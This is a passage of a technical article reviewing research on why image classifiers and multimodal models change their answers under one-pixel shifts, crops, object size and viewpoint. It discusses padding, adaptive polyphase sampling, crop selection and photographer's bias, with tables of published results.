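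Kayhan and van Gemert also retrained several ResNets with the wider padding on a 200-category subset of ImageNet, and compared each network's predictions for pairs of diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels. For ResNet-50, the wider padding reduced the share of pairs with different predictions from 9.8 to 8.6 percent. Zhang's blur layers reduced it to 8.3 percent, and the two changes together reduced it to about 7.3 percent. So padding has an effect separate from that of subsampling, and accounts for perhaps an eighth of the disagreements in this test.

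I expect padding to have less effect at one pixel, since telling two corners apart is a much coarser task than detecting a movement of one pixel. Azulay and Weiss's small CNN without subsampling never changed its answer, even for pictures on a black canvas. If it used zero padding in the usual way, then padding alone didn't change any answers in that test.

VGG16 can get position information from its last layers as well as from padding, because those layers give each position its own weights. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* replaced these per-position weights with global average pooling, and the modified networks lost less accuracy on shifted ImageNet photos.

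### Adaptive polyphase sampling

The other way to separate the causes is to build a network that is unaffected by the movement itself and test whether new content at the edge still changes its output. Chaman and Dokmanić made such a network possible with adaptive polyphase sampling, introduced in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*.

An ordinary stride of 2 always keeps the values at even positions, counting from zero. Adaptive sampling splits the row into its even and odd positions (the "polyphase components") and keeps the part with the larger norm, here the sum of its squared values. In the example below, the row shifts right and wraps around.

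| Shift | Row | Even part (sum of squares) | Odd part (sum of squares) | Adaptive sampling keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 4 0 2 1 3 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 (2) | 4 2 3 0 (29) | 4 2 3 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 4 0 2 1 3 0 | 0 4 2 3 (29) | 1 0 1 0 (2) | 0 4 2 3 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 4 0 2 1 3 | 0 1 0 1 (2) | 0 4 2 3 (29) | 0 4 2 3 |

The ordinary stride keeps the even part in every row, so its total goes from 2 to 9 and back to 2. Adaptive sampling always gives a total of 9. A circular shift only swaps which part sits on the even positions, and may slide the values along.

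A ReLU does no harm after adaptive sampling, because the layer keeps the same set of values whether or not the input is shifted, and any operation on single values then gives the same results. With blurring, the two sets are similar but different, so a threshold can treat them differently. The first shift in the table moves the adaptive layer's output by one place and the second doesn't move it at all, so, as *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) points out, the layer is not equivariant in the usual sense. This doesn't matter for a classifier, since global pooling removes the difference.

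An image has rows and columns, so a stride of 2 gives four possible grids and a stride of *s* gives *s*². The layer sums the squares over all its feature maps and uses the same grid for all of them. Chaman and Dokmanić tested the method on ImageNet with ResNet-18, using circular padding and random circular shifts of up to 32 pixels. None of the networks was trained on shifted images.

| ResNet-18 | Consistency | Top-1 accuracy |
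|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stride | 80.4% | 64.9% |
| Five-pixel blur | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| Adaptive sampling | 100% | 67.1% |
| Adaptive sampling and five-pixel blur | 99.98% | 67.5% |

The missing 0.02 percent is ten images out of 50,000 in which two grids had exactly equal norms. On CIFAR-10, networks with adaptive sampling were perfectly consistent even before training, so the stability comes from the design, not from training. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the fixed rule with one the network learns. In a comparison by Shifman and Weiss, that version reached 69.1 percent accuracy with ResNet-18, against 67.6 percent for the original method, and both were 100 percent consistent.

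### When new content enters

The guarantee holds only if the shift keeps the same values. If the row in the first line of the table shifts one place to the left, the 1 at the start drops out. In a circular shift it would return at the right-hand end, and the layer would still keep 4 2 3 0. If a bright 6 enters there instead, the row becomes 4 0 2 1 3 0 0 6. Its odd part is now 0 1 0 6, whose sum of squares is 37, more than the 29 for 4 2 3 0. The layer therefore switches grids, and one new value at the edge changes the whole output from 4 2 3 0 to 0 1 0 6.

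This is an extreme case, because a real layer sums over thousands of values and one column will seldom change the result. But the critics have a point that doesn't depend on switching grids. Chaman and Dokmanić write that small differences near the border are "amplified and propagated across the whole image" as they pass through the layers, enough to destroy invariance even in a network without subsampling, so they used circular shifts for their main tests.

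They also ran a version on CIFAR-10 with ordinary zero padding and shifted crops. To make the crops, they added three black pixels to each side of every image and cut out a random window of the original size. The table gives the share of images whose predicted label changed.

| Network | Ordinary stride, circular shift | Ordinary stride, shifted crop | Adaptive sampling, circular shift | Adaptive sampling, shifted crop |
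|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 9.2% | 11.1% | 0% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-56 | 8.1% | 8.6% | 0% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 9.1% | 9.2% | 0% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 9.6% | 0% | 4.8% |

The ordinary networks changed their answers about as often under circular shifts, where no content enters or leaves, as they did with shifted crops. This suggests that the edge adds very little. Adaptive sampling removes only about 30 to 50 percent of the changes with shifted crops, which taken alone would suggest that the edge causes at least half of them.

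Both can be true, because the causes overlap. If two labels are nearly tied, either the movement or the new strip may be enough to swap them, so the flip can still happen when one cause is removed. There is therefore no single percentage of flips that comes from the edge. One can only measure how many flips remain without one of the causes.

The CIFAR-10 test also makes the edge unusually important. Shifting a 32-pixel-wide picture by three pixels replaces 9 percent of it with a black stripe instead of more of the scene. A one-pixel shift at ImageNet size replaces a far smaller share.

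### What "fooled" means at one pixel

Shifman and Weiss's experiment is closer to the original question because it uses ImageNet photos and realistic shifts of exactly one input pixel. Their figure of 11 percent for networks built to withstand circular shifts differs from a flip rate in two ways.

First, an adversary chooses the shift. The window can move one pixel in any of eight directions, including diagonals, and the network fails if any of these moves changes its output. Second, the output is the image's closest match among photos of the same category, as measured by the network's internal features, rather than a label.

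Their abstract also reports a "significant change" in representation for about 40 percent of images with DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, a model trained on two billion captioned pictures. That figure uses the same definition. The next table, calculated from their results, gives all four combinations for one-pixel shifts.

| Model | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Match changes, random shift | Match changes, worst shift |
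|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 3.9% | 10.2% | 16.9% | 40.8% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.2% |

Checking whether the closest match stays the same is a very strict test. Among 1,300 photos of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar to the one being matched, so a tiny change in the features can reorder them. The test makes sense for image search, where the user receives the match. But "significant" is a strong word for a changed match, because the test measures a change of rank and not how far the features moved.

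Only the first column is comparable with Azulay and Weiss's flip rates. The alias-free ConvNeXt doesn't change its answer under whole-pixel circular shifts, so its 1 percent flip rate must come from new content at the edge of the crop. If the small ordinary ConvNeXt responds equally to new content, the edge alone is enough to cause about a quarter of its flips. This is a rough estimate from 1,000 photos and two networks of different accuracy.

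### Choosing the same crop twice

Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining, called Robust Inference by Crop Selection. It selects a smaller window inside the input and passes only that window to the network. If the window covers the same piece of the scene before and after the shift, the network receives identical pixels and must give the same answer.

The method scores every possible window using only the pixels inside it, then picks the highest-scoring window among those that score higher than their eight neighbours. The score doesn't have to indicate where the object is. One version multiplies the window by a fixed grid of random numbers, adds up the products and keeps only the remainder after division (a modulo operation). The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to blobs that stand out from their surroundings.

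A window 140 pixels wide fits into a 224-pixel input in 85 positions along each dimension. If the input can move by one pixel either way, its different versions cover 87 positions in total, and 83 of these are in every version. As long as the best of all the windows lies in the shared region, every version selects it. If the best window is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability of this is

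(83/87)² ≈ 91 percent

So an adversary can change the selected window at most 9 percent of the time. In practice the output changes less often than the window, because a good network often gives the same output for two different windows. With DINOv2 and the Mexican hat filter, the worst one-pixel shift changed the closest match for 4.9 percent of the images, down from 37.6 percent. It changed the label for 1.2 percent, and a random shift did so for 0.5 percent.

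According to the abstract, the method loses about 1 percent of accuracy. In the detailed results, DINOv2 fell from 84.1 to 82.4 percent with the Mexican hat filter and to 82.7 with the random one. The two ConvNeXt models lost more, between 4.5 and 5.4 points. Some loss is unsurprising because the selected window covers only 39 percent of the input's area. The guarantee also weakens quickly for larger movements and holds for only 42 percent of images at nine pixels.

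The same method works perfectly for circular shifts, because every circular window of the original also exists in the shifted version, so the same window always gets the highest score. DINOv2 became 100 percent consistent while its accuracy stayed at about 84 percent. A simple step before the network therefore solves the circular problem, and all the remaining difficulty with whole-pixel shifts comes from content that enters or leaves the crop.

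### Vision transformers and multimodal models

Many current image models are vision transformers, and for them the effect of movement is harder to separate from the effect of the crop's edge. A typical transformer divides the picture into patches 16 pixels wide, so each patch is a small crop with its own edges. When the picture moves by one pixel, every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other. *Alias-Free ViT* explains that dividing the picture this way is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16.

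Large-scale training helps with one-pixel shifts but doesn't remove the problem. In Shifman and Weiss's results, the transformers DINOv2 and OpenCLIP have flip rates for random shifts in the same range as ordinary CNNs. A plain transformer trained only on ImageNet did worse on the retrieval test, where a random one-pixel shift changed its closest match 29 percent of the time.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested several transformers against the worst realistic shift in a range. When the crop could move by up to six pixels, the plain transformer lost the most accuracy. When shifts were limited to one pixel, in steps of a sixth of a pixel, it held up better than three designs that include CNN-like features. Only the second test avoided edge artifacts, but the first also allowed much larger movements, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

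For multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures or read text from them, the nearest equivalents to the one-pixel test use steps of two or four pixels. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, which reads text from images, by shrinking each page slightly, placing it on a canvas with 16 pixels to spare, and moving it in two-pixel steps. The tests concentrated on pages with a moderate amount of text, where the error rate fluctuated. For nearly all the pages the model had read badly, at least one position brought the error close to zero. The whole page always stayed on the canvas, so the errors came from how the patch boundaries cut through the letters. Picking the best of many positions makes the model look more accurate than it usually is, just as picking the worst makes it look less accurate.

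*Grid2Matrix* (2026) found a similar dependence without shifting the image. It tested how well the image-processing parts of multimodal models preserve the colours in a grid of cells. Cells inside a patch were easier to recover than cells that straddled a boundary, so recovery could differ substantially between grids of nearly the same density. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the starting point of the patch grid as a variable and combines the outputs from several starting points. For patches 16 pixels wide, there are 256 possible starting points.

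*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured accuracy instead of how often answers changed. Its 49 kinds of alteration include "glass blur", which displaces pixels locally, but not a plain shift. Averaged over nine open models, mild glass blur lowered accuracy on one benchmark by 8.1 points, while severe darkening of the picture lowered it by only 1.6.

The most direct evidence on edges in multimodal models comes from Rosenfeld and colleagues. In one example, a circular shift of two pixels changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer to whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. The probability of "yes" changed by a large amount, so the two answers were not nearly tied. In their main experiment, they circularly shifted pictures left and right by 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels. They also added or removed strips of the same widths on all four sides.

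| Model | Answers changed, circular shift | Answers changed, strip added or removed | Images affected at least once, circular shift | Images affected at least once, strip added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 8% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 7% | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 7% | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 8% | 24% | 21% |
| InternVL | 5% | 5% | 14% | 14% |
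| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 4% | 11% | 11% |

Circular shifts keep every pixel, unlike adding or removing a strip, yet the rates are almost the same for every model. This may be because adding or removing a strip also moves the rest of the picture relative to the patch grid. The circular shifts create a seam, but it is within 16 pixels of the edge, where it will rarely affect the answer to a question about the scene.

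GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old models, and their results come from only 560 images. Progress on this measure looks slow in the one case that allows a rough comparison. On SEEDBench questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 8 percent of its answers after a circular shift, and the newer but smaller Qwen3-VL-2B changed 6.2 percent in Wani and colleagues' 2026 test.

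## How much comes from images unlike the training set

Petrini and colleagues also object that some shift tests use pictures unlike the training photos, which is clearly true of a small photo on a black canvas. Azulay and Weiss agree that such pictures are unfamiliar, and say this is why embedding causes more flips than cropping. Critics can regard flips on unfamiliar pictures as an artefact of the test, but Azulay and Weiss take them as evidence that the network never learned to ignore shifts in general.

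### The same photos at different sizes

To test their explanation, Azulay and Weiss embedded photos at a range of sizes and shifted each one by one input pixel. At about 220 pixels wide, close to the 224 that VGG16 and ResNet50 expect, the answer changed about 10 percent of the time. At about 100 pixels, it changed about 30 percent of the time for the more modern networks. The rate for ordinary crops was 5 to 14 percent, so a photo embedded at nearly its usual size is about as stable as a crop.

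However, other things besides familiarity change with size. The table compares two sizes of a square picture made from a photo 375 pixels wide.

| | 220 pixels wide | 100 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel as a share of the picture's width | 0.45% | 1% |
| Share of a 224-pixel canvas that the picture covers | 96% | 20% |
| Pixels left, as a share of the original photo | 34% | 7% |

A one-pixel step moves the smaller picture 2.2 times as far relative to its width, but this probably explains little of the increase. In Shifman and Weiss's crop test, a random shift nine times as long raised ResNet50's flip rate by only about half, so a relative movement 2.2 times as large is unlikely to triple it.

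The loss of detail is harder to rule out. Shrinking a photo packs the same edges into fewer pixels, which raises the spatial frequencies and causes more aliasing. It also removes details that distinguish similar labels, so the network scores two labels almost equally on more images. Either effect could raise the flip rate even in a network trained on small pictures. The size test can't separate these effects from unfamiliarity because it changes all of them at once.

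### Changing the training instead of the pictures

A better test of familiarity is to keep the test pictures the same and change the training pictures. Azulay and Weiss trained three versions of ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, one on the ordinary pictures, one on pictures randomly shrunk and placed on a black background, and one on pictures randomly enlarged and cropped. They measured how often a one-pixel shift changed each network's prediction at different picture sizes.

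Each kind of extra training helped mainly with the kind of image it used. Training on small images in black frames made the network more stable on such images, even though they contained no more detail than before. Part of the size effect must therefore come from the network's unfamiliarity with these images. But neither kind of training made the network stable under shifts in general.

In the 2018 preprint, Azulay and Weiss used a counting argument to explain why such training falls short. With a subsampling factor of 45, a network would need 45², or 2,025, shifted copies of every training picture to learn complete invariance, and adding rotations and changes of size would multiply that number. This count is right only if a network learns nothing about one position from examples at another, which seems too pessimistic.

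In *Generalization to translation shifts*, Gunasekar (2022) got much better results from far fewer shifts. Azulay and Weiss had trained networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on padded and shrunken ones, which Gunasekar objected mixed a change of position with other changes. To avoid this, Gunasekar put the same frame around the training and test pictures. Each CIFAR-10 picture, 32 pixels wide, started in the middle of a 48-pixel frame filled with the dataset's average colour. In the tests, the picture could occupy any of 17 × 17 positions in the frame.

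| ResNet-18 version | Best accuracy at any position | Worst accuracy at any position |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, no extra training | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Group normalization, no extra training | 91.5% | 88.0% |
| Group normalization, with flips and crops of up to 4 pixels | 96.0% | 95.6% |

In the first row, position matters even though the frame is familiar. Batch normalization rescales the feature maps using averages saved from training, which may no longer fit after the picture moves. Group normalization, which calculates its averages from the current image, reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from 9 points to 3.5. Adding mirror flips and small random crops then almost closed the gap, although the training crops moved the picture by at most 4 pixels and the test moved it by up to 8.

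These results conflict less with Azulay and Weiss's than they appear to. Gunasekar changed only the position of the picture, while the embedding protocol also changes its size and surroundings. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual predictions change. Gunasekar also enlarged the frames from 48 to 224 pixels before giving them to the network, which smoothed the pictures and probably reduced aliasing. A network seems able to extend what it learns about shifts to new positions more easily than to new sizes or backgrounds.

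### Photographer's bias

People usually centre their subject and stand close enough for it to fill much of the frame. Azulay and Weiss call this photographer's bias. To measure it, they hand-labelled ImageNet's training photos in five categories: Tibetan terrier, elephant, pineapple, bagel and rowing paddle. For the terriers, they marked both eyes, then recorded the distance between the eyes and the position of their midpoint. Almost all the terrier photos were centred close-ups of the dog's face, and the other four categories showed a similar bias.

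They then checked all 1,000 ImageNet categories using bounding boxes, taking the centre of each box as the object's position and its height as the object's size. In more than 900 categories, a chi-squared test rejected the hypothesis that positions and sizes were evenly spread (p < 10⁻¹⁰).

That small a probability can result from even a moderate bias, because a typical category contains about 1,300 photos. The centres of large objects also can't be spread evenly across a photo. A box that covers half the photo's area and has the same proportions is 71 percent as wide and as tall as the photo, so its centre has to lie within the middle 29 percent in each direction.

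*Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) measured the bounding boxes in ImageNet's validation set and found that the labelled objects occupy roughly half the image on average. Their centres cluster around the middle of the image, and few are in the corners.

The training procedure makes the objects look larger still. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, compared an object's apparent size in training and testing. The random crops used in training usually enlarge the object, while the standard test resizes the whole photo to 256 pixels before cropping it. For a square photo,

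size in testing ÷ size in training = *σ* · 256/224

where *σ* is the square root of the share of the photo that the training crop covers. If the crop covers a quarter of the photo, *σ* is 0.5 and the object looks 0.57 times as large in the test. Averaged over all crops, the ratio is about 0.8, and at worst it is about a third. Even the standard accuracy test therefore shows the network smaller objects than it trained on.

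Replacing 256 with 100 in the same formula gives an average ratio of about 0.32 for the embedded pictures. The ratio can't exceed 0.45 because *σ* is never more than 1. Under this training recipe, an object in a training crop is therefore always at least 2.2 times as large as in the embedded version of the same photo. Other training photos may contain more distant objects of the same kind, but the bias makes them rare. For a picture 220 pixels wide, the average ratio is 0.7, close to the 0.8 of an ordinary test.

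Touvron and colleagues also took a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels and measured its accuracy on inputs of other sizes. They resized the whole input, so there was no canvas.

| Width of the test input | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 29.4% |
| 128 pixels | 65.4% |
| 224 pixels | 77.0% |
| 288 pixels | 78.4% |
| 448 pixels | 76.6% |

Accuracy is highest at 288 pixels, where the objects are close to their average size in training. It drops steeply on small inputs even without a black frame. Part of this drop occurs because a smaller input shrinks the final feature maps as well as the objects. At 64 pixels the maps measure 2 by 2 instead of 7 by 7, and the averages that reach the last layer are distributed differently than in training.

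### Size, position and background

Fatima and colleagues varied the object's size, position and background separately. They cut the labelled object out of each validation photo, filled the hole by inpainting and resized the background to 224 by 224 pixels. They then pasted the object at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, onto its own background or one from another photo. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scores 76.1 percent on ordinary photos.

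| Object width | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| 84 pixels | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 56 pixels | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

An object's size affects accuracy far more than its position. With objects on their own backgrounds, halving the width of a centred object from 112 to 56 pixels lowers accuracy by 27 points, while moving an object to the corner lowers it by 2 to 6 points. The background also has a large effect, especially for small objects.

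The middle row is closest to the embedding protocol, because an object filling half of a typical embedded photo covers about 13 percent of the input and an 84-pixel object covers 14 percent. Fatima and colleagues didn't measure flip rates, but their results suggest that the network performs poorly on objects of this size even without a shift.

Stronger data augmentation didn't fix all of this. A ResNet-50 trained with it scored 80.3 percent on ordinary photos and did better than the ordinary network in every condition with the object's own background. With a 112-pixel object in the corner of another background, however, it scored 36.4 percent, 10 points lower than the ordinary network.

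In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also found that position made only a small difference on ImageNet. They took crops around nine points in each photo at many zoom levels, and counted a point as successful if any zoom gave the right answer. ResNet-50 succeeded on 96.8 percent of the photos at the centre and on 94.5 to 95.9 percent at the other points. This scoring is generous, but the small difference fits the large size of ImageNet's objects, since an off-centre crop still contains much of the object. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photos chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the rate fell from 46.5 percent at the centre to between 21 and 28 percent elsewhere.

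Newer models that connect images with text can be much more sensitive to position. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 such models on photos of an object placed on, beside or under a piece of furniture. The model had to choose the caption that named both things. A large OpenCLIP model was right 87.6 percent of the time when the object was on the furniture, near the centre of the photo, and 46 percent when it was elsewhere. Objects beside or under furniture may be harder to see for other reasons, so Chew and colleagues also pasted objects of a fixed size onto textured backgrounds. The models were still less accurate away from the centre.

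This preference for the centre isn't universal. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) found that multimodal models were more accurate near the edges than in the middle. Object size has a more consistent effect. Accuracy fell sharply in the same tests as objects shrank, and *CIVET* (2025) reports that every model tested was less accurate on small objects in most cases.

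Small objects remain a problem for the models of late 2026, at least partly because of missing detail. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) measures an object's size in visual tokens, the units into which a multimodal model divides an image. GPT-5.4 found all the symbols on a sheet when they were 2.86 tokens across, but only 75 percent when a change of zoom reduced them to 1.4. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) reports that online services shrink large photos before the model receives them, and that cutting such photos into as many as nine tiles raised accuracy on small objects by 11 to 14.5 points for Claude and Gemini. Accuracy changed in both cases without retraining, so a mismatch with the training images can't be the only reason small objects are hard.

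### Flips on ordinary crops

If unfamiliar images make a network more sensitive to shifts, the effect should also appear without a canvas, because some ImageNet photos are more typical than others. Azulay and Weiss checked this with 1,000 random validation photos, cropped around the centre, and measured how typical each one was by comparing it with the whole training set.

The comparison used ResNet50's final feature maps. Averaging each map over all positions gives a list of 2,048 numbers for a photo, and photos with similar content tend to have similar lists. Azulay and Weiss calculated the normalized correlation between the lists, which is 1 when they have the same pattern. They then averaged the correlations for the ten closest training photos:

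typicality(*x*) = ¹⁄₁₀ · Σ corr(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*x*ₖ))

Here *φ* is the list of features, and *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the ten training photos most similar to *x*. A centred close-up of a dog's face scores much higher than a photo of the same dog at a distance, among several other objects.

Under the crop protocol, the flip rate was close to zero for the most typical photos and approached 30 percent for the least typical, about the same as for small pictures on a canvas. VGG16 and InceptionResNetV2 showed nearly the same pattern as ResNet50, although the measure of typicality used only ResNet50's features.

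This is the best reason not to dismiss the effect as an artefact of embedding. The least typical photos came from the standard test set and had no black frame or invented pixels. The networks had also trained on crops made the same way.

The 30 percent figure should not be applied to ordinary photos in general, because most photos in the test set are much more stable than that. The PyTorch networks changed their answers on 6 to 7 percent of crops. If the average flip rate is 6 percent, at most a fifth of the photos can belong to groups with a rate of 30 percent, and only if the rest never flip. A camera trap or security camera has no photographer to centre the subject or step closer, so its pictures could easily be less like the training set and have a higher flip rate.

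The typicality test is weaker because Azulay and Weiss sorted existing photos by typicality and didn't change how typical any photo was. A distant dog among other objects is unlike the training photos, but it is also small, and several labels may fit the picture. Any of these could leave two labels nearly tied. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence in its answer also predicted how stable the other networks would be, though apparently less well than typicality did. The difficulty of the photos may therefore explain part of the pattern.

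Unfamiliarity also isn't enough on its own to cause the flips, since Azulay and Weiss's network without subsampling stayed stable even at unfamiliar sizes. Most likely, subsampling makes a network sensitive to shifts, and training then suppresses most of that sensitivity for familiar images. If so, no fixed share of the flips can be attributed to unfamiliar images, just as no fixed share can be attributed to the edge of the crop.

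### Networks trained on evenly spread views

A possible remedy is to train on data without photographer's bias. Madan, Li and colleagues (2021) tried this with computer graphics in *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting*. They rendered 440 three-dimensional models from 11 categories, each under 1,000 random combinations of camera and lighting. The objects appeared at many positions, angles and distances, but all had the same plain material and a constant background, so neither texture nor scenery could be used to identify the category.

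They then took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for a nearby camera position or lighting that would make the network mislabel them. They tried a set of small changes, kept those that most reduced the probability of the correct label, and tried new changes similar to those, for up to 15 rounds. The table gives the share of images that the network still labelled correctly.

| Network | Two-dimensional shifts | Camera search | Lighting search |
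|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82% | 29% | 67% |
| Network with Zhang's blur | 90% | 55% | 80% |
| Network with adaptive sampling | 96% | 47% | 76% |
| Vision transformer | 47% | 15% | 46% |

For 71 percent of the images, the search found a change of less than 3.6 percent in the camera's position that made ResNet-18 fail. Madan and colleagues concluded that unbiased data and shift-invariant designs are necessary but not sufficient.

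The column for two-dimensional shifts is the most relevant to the original dispute. Evenly spread training data didn't make the ordinary ResNet stable under these shifts, but adaptive sampling removed most of the failures with the same data. This supports Azulay and Weiss's view that the architecture matters. The camera results go beyond their question, because moving a camera around an object changes which surfaces are visible, and shift invariance can't correct for that.

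There are two reasons to be cautious about the camera results. First, ResNet-18 was only 75 percent accurate on random test images of objects it had trained on, so errors were common and a search will often find one nearby. Second, the training data was sparse. The camera alone has ten adjustable dimensions, and covering every combination of two values for each would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, views. With 1,000 views per object, a test image can come from the same distribution as the training images and still be quite far from the nearest one. Such an image might not count as typical by Azulay and Weiss's measure.

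In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photos. They rendered objects from 100 ImageNet categories, with 5,000 combinations of camera, lighting and background for each object, and tested 20 networks. For every image, they calculated a margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label.

On average across the networks, moving the camera away from the object reduced the margin more than any other change. Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest influences in every network, from AlexNet to recent transformers. Galella and colleagues attribute this to a bias in ImageNet, which presumably has few photos taken from far away or from unusually high or low angles. But they didn't count such photos in the training set, and a distant object also occupies fewer pixels, so the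 same doubt applies here as to the picture-size test.

Madan and colleagues, by contrast, trained their networks on images from the whole range of views and found failures spread across that range, with no clear pattern in the camera positions. Photographer's bias may therefore have more effect on which pictures a network gets wrong than on whether small changes can fool it at all.
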